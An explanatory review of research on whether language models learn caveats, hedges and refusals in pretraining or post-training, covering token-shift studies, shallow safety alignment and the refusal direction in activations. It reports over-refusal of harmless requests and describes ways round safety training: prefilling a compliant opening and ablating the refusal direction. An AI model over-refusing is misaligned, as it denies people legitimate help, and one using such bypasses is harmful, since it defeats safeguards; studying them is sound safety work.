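# Where language models learn to caveat, warn and hedge

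## Caveats, warnings, hedges and refusals, and the stages of training that could teach them

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often remind the reader to see a professional, point out dangers or express doubt, and they sometimes decline to answer. They could have learned these habits from the enormous body of human text they are first trained on, since people write in all these ways too. They could also have learned them later, when developers trained them to behave as assistants and chose what a good answer looks like. The source matters to anyone who wants to change the habits, because it determines which data to change.

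Suppose a user asks how to strip the paint from an old window frame, and a chatbot answers:

> In a 1930s house, that paint probably contains lead. Dry sanding will fill the room with poisonous dust, so it's safer to keep the surface wet while you scrape. This is only general guidance, and it's best to have a certified inspector test the paint first.

"Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty about a claim. Its opposite is a strengthener, such as "I'm sure" or "definitely", which expresses certainty. The sentence about dust is a warning, a notice that an action or some content may do harm. "This is only general guidance" begins a caveat, a sentence that limits or qualifies the answer. If the user had asked about a rash, the caveat might have been "I'm not a doctor", which is a medical disclaimer.

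A more cautious chatbot might write, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with removing paint that may contain lead." This is a refusal because it declines the request. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) count partial as well as complete refusals. They separate requests that a model should not fulfil, usually for safety, from requests that it cannot fulfil, for instance because it lacks the information. The paint refusal is also an over-refusal, because the request is harmless and only resembles a harmful one.

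Caveats, warnings, hedges and refusals can overlap. "I can't give medical advice, but ibuprofen usually helps" is part refusal and part disclaimer, and "usually" is a hedge. But a developer can remove one of these habits and leave the rest, so a finding about refusals does not necessarily apply to hedges.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data for every stage and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence of training stages.

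Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The model learns only to predict the next token, and nobody marks its answers as good or bad. If posts on a health forum tend to end with advice to see a doctor, the model learns that pattern. Recent web text also includes conversations with earlier chatbots, including refusals, which may be one reason some models refuse before any fine-tuning.

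Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens of selected text, mostly to strengthen maths, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, point out that the mid-training data already contains Tulu 3, an older collection of fine-tuning data that the developers drew on again for the next stage. "Base model" usually means a model that has learned only to predict text, before any fine-tuning as an assistant. Olmo 3's base model technically fits that definition, but it has already been trained on many assistant answers.

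In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations and learns to imitate the answers, including any caveats in them, even ones nobody meant to teach. Developers often have another model write the examples, and the model being trained can learn that model's habits too.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked better. Developers either train a reward model on the pairs and use it to score new answers during reinforcement learning (RLHF), or adjust the chat model on the pairs directly, most often by direct preference optimization (DPO). The model can learn to add or drop a caveat depending on whether the better answer in a pair tends to have it, so nobody has to write the caveat themselves. Olmo 3 goes through DPO, then reinforcement learning on general chat and on tasks such as maths and code, whose answers a program can check.

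Developers can also add caveats without further training by placing a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message. It might include a line such as "recommend a doctor in every answer about health". Instructions that don't mention caution can also make a model hedge. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied only the roles in the prompts: an employee answering a boss, a suspect answering an interrogator, a citizen answering a monarch. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or in numbers, or not at all. When answering a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. So a count of hedges in a commercial chatbot's answers reflects its prompt as well as its training, unless the researcher controls the prompt.

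### Hedging and warning in human text

Academic writers hedge to avoid claiming more than their data support, and to soften criticism of colleagues. Much everyday hedging has little to do with doubt. A teacher who tells a student "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be certain the student did. Ulmer and colleagues report in their review of the linguistics that people hedge more with someone of higher status, such as a manager or a parent, and more when the stakes are serious, as with a bad financial decision. Hedging also protects the speaker. Confident speakers persuade at first, but they lose more trust than speakers who hedged when they turn out to be wrong.

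Hedging words are imprecise. Across the studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners also take it to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if both conditions are equally common. A model that imitates human hedging will therefore learn to hedge out of politeness, deference and fear of blame as well as doubt, as seems to have happened in the monarch experiment. This makes a "perhaps" in a chatbot's answer weak evidence that the answer is likely to be wrong.

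Disclaimers and warnings follow more rigid conventions. Health websites print "not medical advice" notices, largely to limit their liability. People on internet forums preface legal opinions with "I am not a lawyer" so often that the phrase has an abbreviation, IANAL. Fan-fiction archives ask authors to label stories with graphic violence. Some research papers also carry content warnings, and one by von Recum and colleagues opens with a notice about "potentially offensive or upsetting content".

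These notices mostly appear at the top of a story or the foot of a web page and cover the whole document. A chatbot that puts one in the middle of a reply has at least changed the usual placement. Pretraining data may also contain fewer of them than the web does, because developers remove duplicate text and thousands of sites share the same footer word for word. Human text clearly supplies the wording of caveats and many of the occasions for them, but it doesn't determine how often an assistant should use them.

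### Taught or elicited

Finding refusals in fine-tuning data doesn't show that the model lacked the habit of refusing beforehand. Still, the usual assumption is that pretraining has little to do with refusals. Von Recum and colleagues state without qualification that models learn to refuse in post-training, the common name for SFT and preference tuning together. They have some support for this, having collected and labelled more than 8,600 refusals from public datasets for these stages.

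Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, propose a rival account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, human and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot is cautious because the model has settled on a cautious character. They cite work that found an internal direction associated with assistant-like behaviour in chat models, and found the same direction in the models before post-training, where it seemed to represent helpful human characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that directions for character traits, extracted early in pretraining, still steered the model after all its post-training.

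Marks and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't fit their idea well. Fine-tuning seems to have taught small models to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document headed as instructions for making anthrax, the model changed the subject every time. The text contained no user or assistant, so this is hard to attribute to the Assistant's character. They think such observations settle little either way, which seems fair, but the anthrax result is relevant here because changing the subject is very close to refusing.

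The mathematics of preference tuning shows why the two pictures are hard to separate. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the standard objective, which rewards good answers and penalises drift from the starting model. Write $p_0$ for the starting model's probabilities, $q$ for those after ideal training, $R$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same question,

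$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}.$$

Let $a$ stand for answers with a caveat and $b$ for answers without, and suppose the starting model adds a caveat once in 100 answers. The first term on the right is then about −4.6, so caveats reach half of all answers once their reward advantage is 4.6β. If the starting model adds one only once in a million answers, the required advantage is 13.8β, just three times as large. Training could therefore make almost any behaviour common in principle, but a model that produces a caveat once in a million tries will hardly ever produce one during training for the reward to reinforce. Li and Liu therefore define elicitation as training that makes more frequent what a model can already practically produce within a limited number of attempts, and creation as training that widens that range.

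Caveats pass that test almost too easily, since any decent base model can write "consult a professional". Li and Liu expect many changes of style and format to count as elicitation. For habits, the useful question is whether the model already connects a kind of request with a kind of reply. A stage of training *teaches* a behaviour if it creates that connection, and *elicits* the behaviour if it only brings out a connection that was already there.

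From outside, the two can look identical. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score before fine-tuning, and that the score can rise afterwards in both cases. They propose to measure how much information the model absorbed on the way:

$$\text{EDL} = (e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n) - n\bar{e}.$$

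Here $e_1$ is the model's error on the first of $n$ training examples just before it learns from that example, $e_2$ is its error on the second, and so on. The finished model's average error on new examples is $\bar{e}$, so the subtracted term is the total error it would still make on $n$ new examples. The difference is the amount of information, in bits, that the model gained from training. A habit that requires only a small change to the model should add few bits. Caveats complicate this measure because learning the format of an answer also affects it early in training, and a caveat is partly format.

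### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest way to look for the origin of a habit is to ask successive checkpoints the same questions and see where the behaviour changes, but few models can be studied this way. *Represented but misread* (2026) used three base models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training: OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) used such checkpoints and found that one Olmo 3 model's safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

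Comparing checkpoints shows when a behaviour changed, but not why. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes an experiment in which a first round of fine-tuning left two behaviours at or near zero. A second round, on 1,000 questions with answers that displayed only one of the behaviours, brought out both. Without the first round, the second brought out only the behaviour it targeted. Anyone comparing checkpoints would have credited the other behaviour to the second round instead of the first.

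Base models are also hard to compare with fine-tuned ones because they often don't answer the question. Rosser and Lee rated the mid-trained Olmo 3 as giving a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time, against 98% for the published fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model produces more caveats, that may be partly because it answers more often.

Training data attribution works backwards, from a behaviour to the examples that might have caused it. A common tool is the influence function, which scores a training example $z$ against an output $z'$:

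$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ describes how the model's error on a text changes as its parameters change. The score is high when learning from $z$ would also make $z'$ more likely, with $H$ correcting for the curvature of the error. It is meant to estimate how the likelihood of $z'$ would change if developers removed $z$ and retrained the model, since actually retraining for every example would take an infeasible amount of compute. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) points out that two methods can rank examples differently and both be correct, because one estimates the effect of full retraining and the other estimates the effect of a small local update.

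Influence scores can also reflect the wrong feature. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a given property, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. On average they did, but unevenly. For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", only 19% of the ten top-scoring Wikipedia sentences mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, or the equivalent pair, and 66% mentioned just one. A page might likewise score highly for a medical disclaimer because of the surrounding medical vocabulary.

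Attribution only estimates how training examples affect a behaviour. To test the estimate, researchers remove or change the suspect examples, retrain with the same recipe and measure the behaviour again. If the two runs differ only in those examples, and the behaviour changes by more than chance would explain, the examples caused the change. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a case in which OLMo 2 7B began, during preference tuning, to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the flagged examples and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%.

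The test needs a control, because training on less data can change behaviour by itself. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly harmful, with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and then removed half of the mixture in various ways:

| Examples removed | Risky examples among them | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
| 6,000 at random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
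| 6,000 with the highest influence scores | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| 6,000 chosen by a language model that read each one | 5,837 | 0.00% |

Without the random row, the influence scores would look much more useful than they were.

If a behaviour persists after some training data is removed, that is weaker evidence about its cause than if the behaviour disappears. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported a set of facts, accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models were getting most of what they knew from elsewhere. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* reports that dropping certain prompts from the SFT data left two unwanted behaviours in place, while keeping the prompts and having a different model write the answers removed both. Deleting examples alone would not have shown that the behaviours depended on which model wrote the answers.

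The computing power these tests require limits which training stages anyone can run them on. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the pretraining, mid-training and long-document training of their 32-billion-parameter model, using up to 1,024 processors at a time, and about nine days on post-training, including several runs of each stage. A small team can repeat a fine-tuning run with the refusals removed from its data, but can't repeat pretraining with every web disclaimer removed, so arguments that a habit began in pretraining more often have to rely on checkpoints and attribution.

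## Which words a chat model changes from its base model

Researchers can compare a chat model with its base model without any retraining, by checking how likely the base model would have been to produce each token of the chat model's answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues did this with open models from 2023 in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2024). The models are old now, but much of the later argument about what fine-tuning adds starts from their result.

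The chat model first answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position in the answer, the researchers give the base model the question and the chat model's text so far, and check how it ranks the chat model's next token. The position is unshifted if that token ranks first and marginal if it ranks second or third. If it ranks lower, the position is shifted, because the base model would seldom produce that token there. The base model is always given the chat model's text, even where it would have written something different.

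Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the chat model answers, "Great question! Cooked rice keeps for four days. Remember that this is only a general guide." With each word and punctuation mark as one token, the (invented) ranks might be:

| Chat model's token | Base model's first choice | Rank of the chat model's token | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | Cooked | 40 | Shifted |
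| keeps | lasts | 2 | Marginal |
| Remember | (end of answer) | 25 | Shifted |
| general | rough | 2 | Marginal |
| The other 15 | The same | 1 | Unshifted |

The caveat at the end is nine tokens long, and only its first token is shifted. After "Remember that this is only a", the base model can predict the rest on its own.

Lin and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 questions. In Llama-2-7b-chat's answers, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were among the base model's top three choices, which leaves 7.8% shifted. The shifted share was 4.8% for Vicuna, a chat model that other developers made from the same base model by SFT alone, and 5.2% for Mistral-7b-instruct. Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, given the same preceding text. The shifted tokens included "Thank", "However",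 "cannot", "sorry" and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which typically opened a closing reminder. They also included the marker that ends an answer, so the chat models stopped where their base models would have continued.

Llama-2-7b-chat's answers averaged 247 words, so with 7.8% of tokens shifted, a typical answer contained at least about 19 shifted tokens. Some of the shift comes from the test set-up. A fifth of the questions were from collections of harmful requests, which made "cannot" and "sorry" more likely than in ordinary use. Each chat model also got its official format and the system prompt its developers recommended, while the base model got a plain question-and-answer template. One list of shifted tokens includes "truth", "fair", "respect" and the start of "prejudice", which seem more likely to come from a system prompt than from training.

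The two models' predictions also became more alike as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token was on average within the base model's top five, and near the end the base model often gave it a probability close to 1. "Remember" is an exception, because the models differ on it even though it tends to come at the end of an answer.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and URIAL

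Lin and colleagues took their result as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which LIMA proposed in 2023 after its team turned a 65-billion-parameter base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 example conversations. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which of the many kinds of text it can already write to use with a user. If this holds for caveats, a base model should start producing them as soon as its prompt makes clear that it is writing as a careful assistant.

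Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a 671-word prompt that leaves the model itself unchanged. It consists of a system prompt adapted from Llama-2-chat's and three sample questions with answers. On harmful requests, ChatGPT rated the safety of the plain Llama-2-7b base model at 1.57 out of 5. Three ordinary examples raised the score only to 1.97, but URIAL raised it to 4.29, and a version with eight examples reached 4.97. The fine-tuned chat model scored 5.00.

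The disclaimers, however, were already in the prompt. One sample question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answer is an apology and a refusal, followed by a suggestion to talk to someone and a closing sentence that starts with "Remember". The answer to another question, about interrogating a suspect, ends with a similar reminder. Lin and colleagues deliberately wrote the answers using the kinds of tokens their analysis had found to be shifted. If a base model adds a reminder after reading two of these answers, it has picked up the pattern from its prompt, which shows that it learns the habit easily but not that it already had it.

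A less prominent result is better evidence. Lin and colleagues also tested the larger Llama-2-70b base model with the system prompt and a single example, a harmless answer about renewable energy. It scored 4.88 for safety, compared with 1.50 without the system prompt or example. The system prompt forbade harmful content and allowed the model to reject controversial topics, but neither it nor the example demonstrated a refusal or listed which requests to refuse. The model must therefore have got from pretraining most of its sense of which requests were harmful. The score doesn't measure how often the model added caveats, because a blunt refusal and a gentle one full of reminders can both earn a 5.

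Fine-tuning seems to have changed which requests the model refused. When asked for a good twist for a murder mystery, the chat version of Llama-2-70b refused and proposed a scavenger hunt instead, while the base model with URIAL offered ten twists. This is one hand-picked case, but it suggests that a base model can refuse requests without refusing harmless ones as readily as the chat model does.

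*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) also recovered assistant behaviour from base models, using example answers and rough hints about what the new answer should contain. The base models' answers then resembled those of fine-tuned models as closely as the fine-tuned models' answers resembled each other. The hints make this an easy test for caveats, because a hint can mention one.

The hypothesis has always been vague about what counts as superficial. Critics pointed out that on many tasks, performance keeps improving long after the first thousand examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague wording with a quantity:

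$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model with weights $\theta$. The program may contain a prompt, training data or weight changes, so all three can be compared. Under the hypothesis, short programs that use a pretrained model can perform many hard tasks.

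A program of 4,358 bits raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school maths problems, though no pretrained model in the study had exceeded 29.6% unaided. The pretrained 7B model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best performance, while the post-trained version improved little beyond 10,000 bits. Pretraining had already made this performance possible, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach it, perhaps partly because the post-training data included examples of the same tasks.

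Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure caveats, but an instruction to add one is a very short program, so caveats would easily pass their test. Because passing is so easy, as it is with Li and Liu's test, the result doesn't explain why a chat model adds caveats without being asked.

Researchers still dispute how far the pattern extends beyond style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that the abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggested. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token-shift test on maths and reasoning tasks and found that SFT shifted considerably more tokens than reinforcement learning did. Much of the extra shift concerned what to say and how to present it. Rewarding correct maths puts little pressure on a model to change its style, so this result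 fits the idea that habits of style come mostly from imitated answers. The result may not hold for reinforcement learning that rewards pleasant or cautious chat.

### Training on answers without questions

URIAL's examples still pair each request with a reply. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) removed the requests. Its method, Response Tuning, trains a base model on assistant answers alone, so the model can learn what such answers look like but not which question each belongs to. Human raters judged 97% of answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way to be acceptable, compared with 5% for the base model.

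They then mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, again leaving out the requests. If fine-tuning had to teach the connection between a dangerous request and a refusal, these models should have refused at random. The table gives average refusal rates over four sets of unsafe requests, with ordinary training on request-answer pairs for comparison. The Alpaca and LIMA collections supplied the ordinary answers.

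| Base model and answers | Answers only, no refusals added | Answers only, 500 refusals | Requests and answers, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIMA | 38% | 85% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B, LIMA | 24% | 41% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Alpaca | 21% | 45% | 90% |

The results in the first two rows are much stronger than those in the last two. On harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones, Gemma-2-9B's refusals rose only from 17% to 32%, so it had apparently connected the refusals with the right kind of request by itself. For Mistral, 500 refusals worked worse than 100, which had produced a rate of 60%. An and colleagues suggest that larger models with more pretraining have absorbed more of the skill. Gemma's two sizes fit that explanation well enough, but Mistral has nearly as many parameters as Llama.

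The design is also flawed because the added refusals explained which rule the request broke, so a model could learn from them to associate certain topics with refusing. Some of the 42% in the first row may also come from the training data, because GPT-4 wrote the Alpaca answers and could have passed on its own caution. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate was only 19% after training on answers by human annotators with no refusals added. But Llama-3.1-8B showed no such drop, so GPT-4's caution can't be the full explanation.

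Response Tuning is therefore good evidence that some base models can already tell which requests call for a refusal. But An and colleagues counted an answer as compliance if it opened with a disclaimer and then gave the information, so the paper provides no evidence about caveats or warnings.

### What a shifted token is evidence of

The base model may already have been writing a shifted token fairly often before fine-tuning. A token that ranks fourth in the base model can have a probability of 5%, and it counts as shifted if fine-tuning raises that to 60%. The method treats it the same as a token that ranked four-thousandth. A shifted "However" therefore shows that the chat model is more likely than the base model to write the word at that point, but not that fine-tuning created the habit. By Li and Liu's calculation, even a fairly rare habit needs only a modest reward to become common.

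Later work makes the milder reading more likely for many shifted tokens. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the comparison on Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, and found that base and chat models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. At those points many continuations are almost equally likely, so a small shift in probability can change which one ranks first. Examples include the first word of an answer and the point after the last fact, where a writer could stop, add a detail or add a reminder.

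*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured that openness as a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Fine-tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2 in one case. Giving a base model a short opening in the style of a chat model also made its branching factor drop quickly, so the base model could already produce these narrower continuations without fine-tuning.

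Refusals behave the same way. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave each token of written refusals to 256 harmful requests, one refusal per request. The probability rose steeply over the first few tokens, then levelled off at around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose, where there are many ways to say the same thing.

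But the base models were also confident when continuing harmful answers to the same requests. To finish a refusal that someone else has started, a model only needs a general tendency to continue text the way it began. Finishing one is evidence that pretraining supplied the wording, but almost no evidence about whether the model would have started to refuse on its own. Experiments that get base models to refuse without such an opening are better evidence about that.

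The comparison also depends on the base model's training data. The same test on Olmo 3 would attribute to the base model anything the model had learned from assistant answers during mid-training, so fine-tuning would appear to have had less effect.

### Why safety training changes the first words most

Shifts tend to come early in the answer, especially in refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traced the effect of safety training in Llama-2 and Gemma mostly to the first few tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the chat and base models, a measure of how much their predictions differ, fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on. Because the effect is concentrated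 at the start, a model that would normally refuse may comply if someone else writes the first few words of a compliant answer.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the base model's ability to continue a response once it has the first few words. In SFT, if the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. If the base model gives "Sorry" a 1% chance as the first word, the push is 0.99, but if it already gives "can't" a 95% chance a few words later, the push there is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for both SFT and DPO, but their proof assumes that the later probabilities approach 1. The measured ones were nearer 0.5, which would leave about half the push. The mechanism explains why the first tokens change most, but probably not why the later ones change so little.

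Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, has a different explanation, for training that scores whole answers. Let $h_t$ be the harm to expect from the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. The training signal at position $t$ is then

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right].$$

The covariance measures how much the choice of token $y_t$ affects how harmful the finished answer is. Once an answer has begun with a clear refusal, hardly any choice of later words would make it more or less harmful, so the covariance is close to zero and training leaves those words as the base model would have written them. Young concludes that standard training, however well developers carry it out, can't change the words after the point where the answer's harmfulness is determined.

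That conclusion looks too strong for actual models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far safety training lowers the log-probability of the words in unsafe answers. With the usual training, the average drop at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3, which makes each of those words about 27 times less likely. Changing the order of the training examples raised the drop to 9.0. So ordinary safety training does affect later words, at least when the answer is already unsafe, and the depth of the effect depends partly on the training method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar in models' internal activations. When the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, the activations at that point still clearly indicated that the content was harmful.

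In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described current safety training as changing little beyond the first few tokens of a response. Its method has the model assess the request before deciding how to respond, and the difference from the base model then spreads across the whole assessment.

All of this work concerns refusals, and closing caveats probably behave differently. The opening words usually settle whether a response is a refusal, but the first sentence of an answer about cooked rice doesn't determine whether the last one will start with "Remember". If a reward model scores an answer higher for a final reminder, part of the score is undetermined until the end, and Young's formula, with reward in place of harm, predicts a training signal there. That would explain why "Rem", late in the response, is among the shifted tokens. A developer who looked only at the first few tokens would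 then find most of what safety training did to refusals but could miss what it did to caveats.

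## Refusals by models that have had no fine-tuning

In September 2024, interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, and let each write its whole reply. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) later reported that another base model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 21% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones, so a base model can refuse selectively.

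The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method misses refusals that are worded differently, which are probably more common in a base model that has not been trained to use these phrases. It also fails to distinguish moral objections from admissions of ignorance, because "I cannot" can introduce either.

The prompt also matters, because a base model needs some sign that an answer should come next. The researchers formatted each request as a turn in a conversation, followed by a label for the next speaker. Gemma's official template uses the label "model", but with it the Gemma base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so they changed the label to "assistant". The base models were therefore predicting what an assistant would say. One reader suggested that they would probably predict fewer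 scruples if the speaker were a henchman, which is close to Marks and colleagues' view that models learn many characters in pretraining.

The prompts contained no example of a refusal and no rule about harm, so the models must have learned to refuse from their pretraining data. Von Recum and colleagues' statement that models learn to refuse in post-training is therefore too strong. It is less clear what in the pretraining data the models learned this from.

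### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pretraining data could have included ChatGPT's refusals. Many of their own refusals read much like a chat model's. LLaMA 1 is a better test of whether a model refuses without having seen such examples, because Meta collected all of the model's web text before ChatGPT came out. The books and code in its training data are unlikely to contain chatbot-style refusals.

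LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, or claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Vicuna, its chat version, gave long moral explanations. A base model can evidently learn to refuse without chatbot text, though such text may well be why later base models refuse the way ChatGPT does.

One of the researchers then tried Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, a public text collection that also predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of the harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt added, it refused all of them, again often by claiming it was unable to comply. That prompt describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it doesn't mention harm. The researcher gave no matching figure for harmless requests, so Pythia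 may have been refusing everything.

Readers of the results proposed several other explanations. One reader suggested that Gemma 2 refuses because Google filtered its pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. If a filter removes pages where somebody answers a dangerous question and keeps those where somebody declines, a refusal becomes the more likely continuation. The reader withdrew this explanation after considering LLaMA 1's refusals.

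Alibaba included instruction data and text written by Qwen 1.5 in the pretraining data for its successor, Qwen2. Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data, because its base model handled the official chat template without trouble, which would be surprising if its training data had contained nothing like that template.

The simplest suggested explanation was that base models learn to refuse from the internet, where people often write "Sorry, I can't help with that", usually because they don't know the answer. This fits LLaMA 1 well, since many of its refusals claimed inability. But the phrase being common doesn't explain why the Llama 3.1 base model refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Perhaps people seldom answer harmful requests in public, so the training data contains few other replies to them.

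A cleaner test is now possible with talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, a base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It has a modern counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training computation. If the old model refused harmful requests, chatbot text could not have contributed to the refusals. A difference between the two models would be harder to interpret, because modern text differs from pre-1931 text in many ways besides the presence of chatbot output.

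### The refusal direction

Counting refusals shows what a base model does, but not whether its chat version refuses by the same internal means. To investigate that, researchers look at activations, the long lists of numbers with which a model represents each token as it passes through the layers. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other:

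$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result $r$ is the refusal direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations average (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8).

A new request with activations (5, 5) lies 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 units along this direction, compared with 1.4 units for the average harmless request. Removing the direction subtracts those 7 units, or (4.2, 5.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6), the part of the activation perpendicular to it. Adding $r$ to the harmless average, (1, 1), gives the harmful average, (4, 5).

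*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied both operations to open chat models. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that "single" was a simplification, since different kinds of refusal have different directions, though these have a large component in common. Removing a direction computed from all 11 sets together suppressed refusals of every kind.

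In the 2024 base-model experiment, researchers took directions from both base and chat models and applied them to the base models. Adding a direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%, but it also made the base models refuse harmless ones. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, removing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

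LLaMA 1 didn't fit that conclusion. Adding a refusal direction did make the model refuse, although the base model's own direction often produced claims of incompetence instead of moral refusals. Removing a direction had little effect on the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 1, removing its own direction suppressed refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. LLaMA 1 may have several mechanisms for refusing, or a separate direction may control its claims of inability. It was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, so the difference may have nothing to do with its older training text.

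Removing a direction from a model's activations gives stronger evidence that the model's refusals depend on it than adding the direction does. If refusals disappear when the direction is removed, they must have depended on it in some way, whereas adding enough of it can make a model refuse even if the model never uses that direction on its own.

The method also finds its direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than refused requests with answered ones. This makes little difference in a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and almost no harmless ones. But if a base model refuses half of the harmful requests, the direction could mostly reflect the harm in the request and only partly the tendency to refuse.

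### Does fine-tuning keep the base model's direction?

If fine-tuning only strengthens an existing mechanism, a direction taken from the base model should also control refusals in the chat model. Du and colleagues tested this on three pairs of models. They computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tried it on 100 of each. The table shows how often the chat models refused.

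| Chat model | Harmful requests, unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
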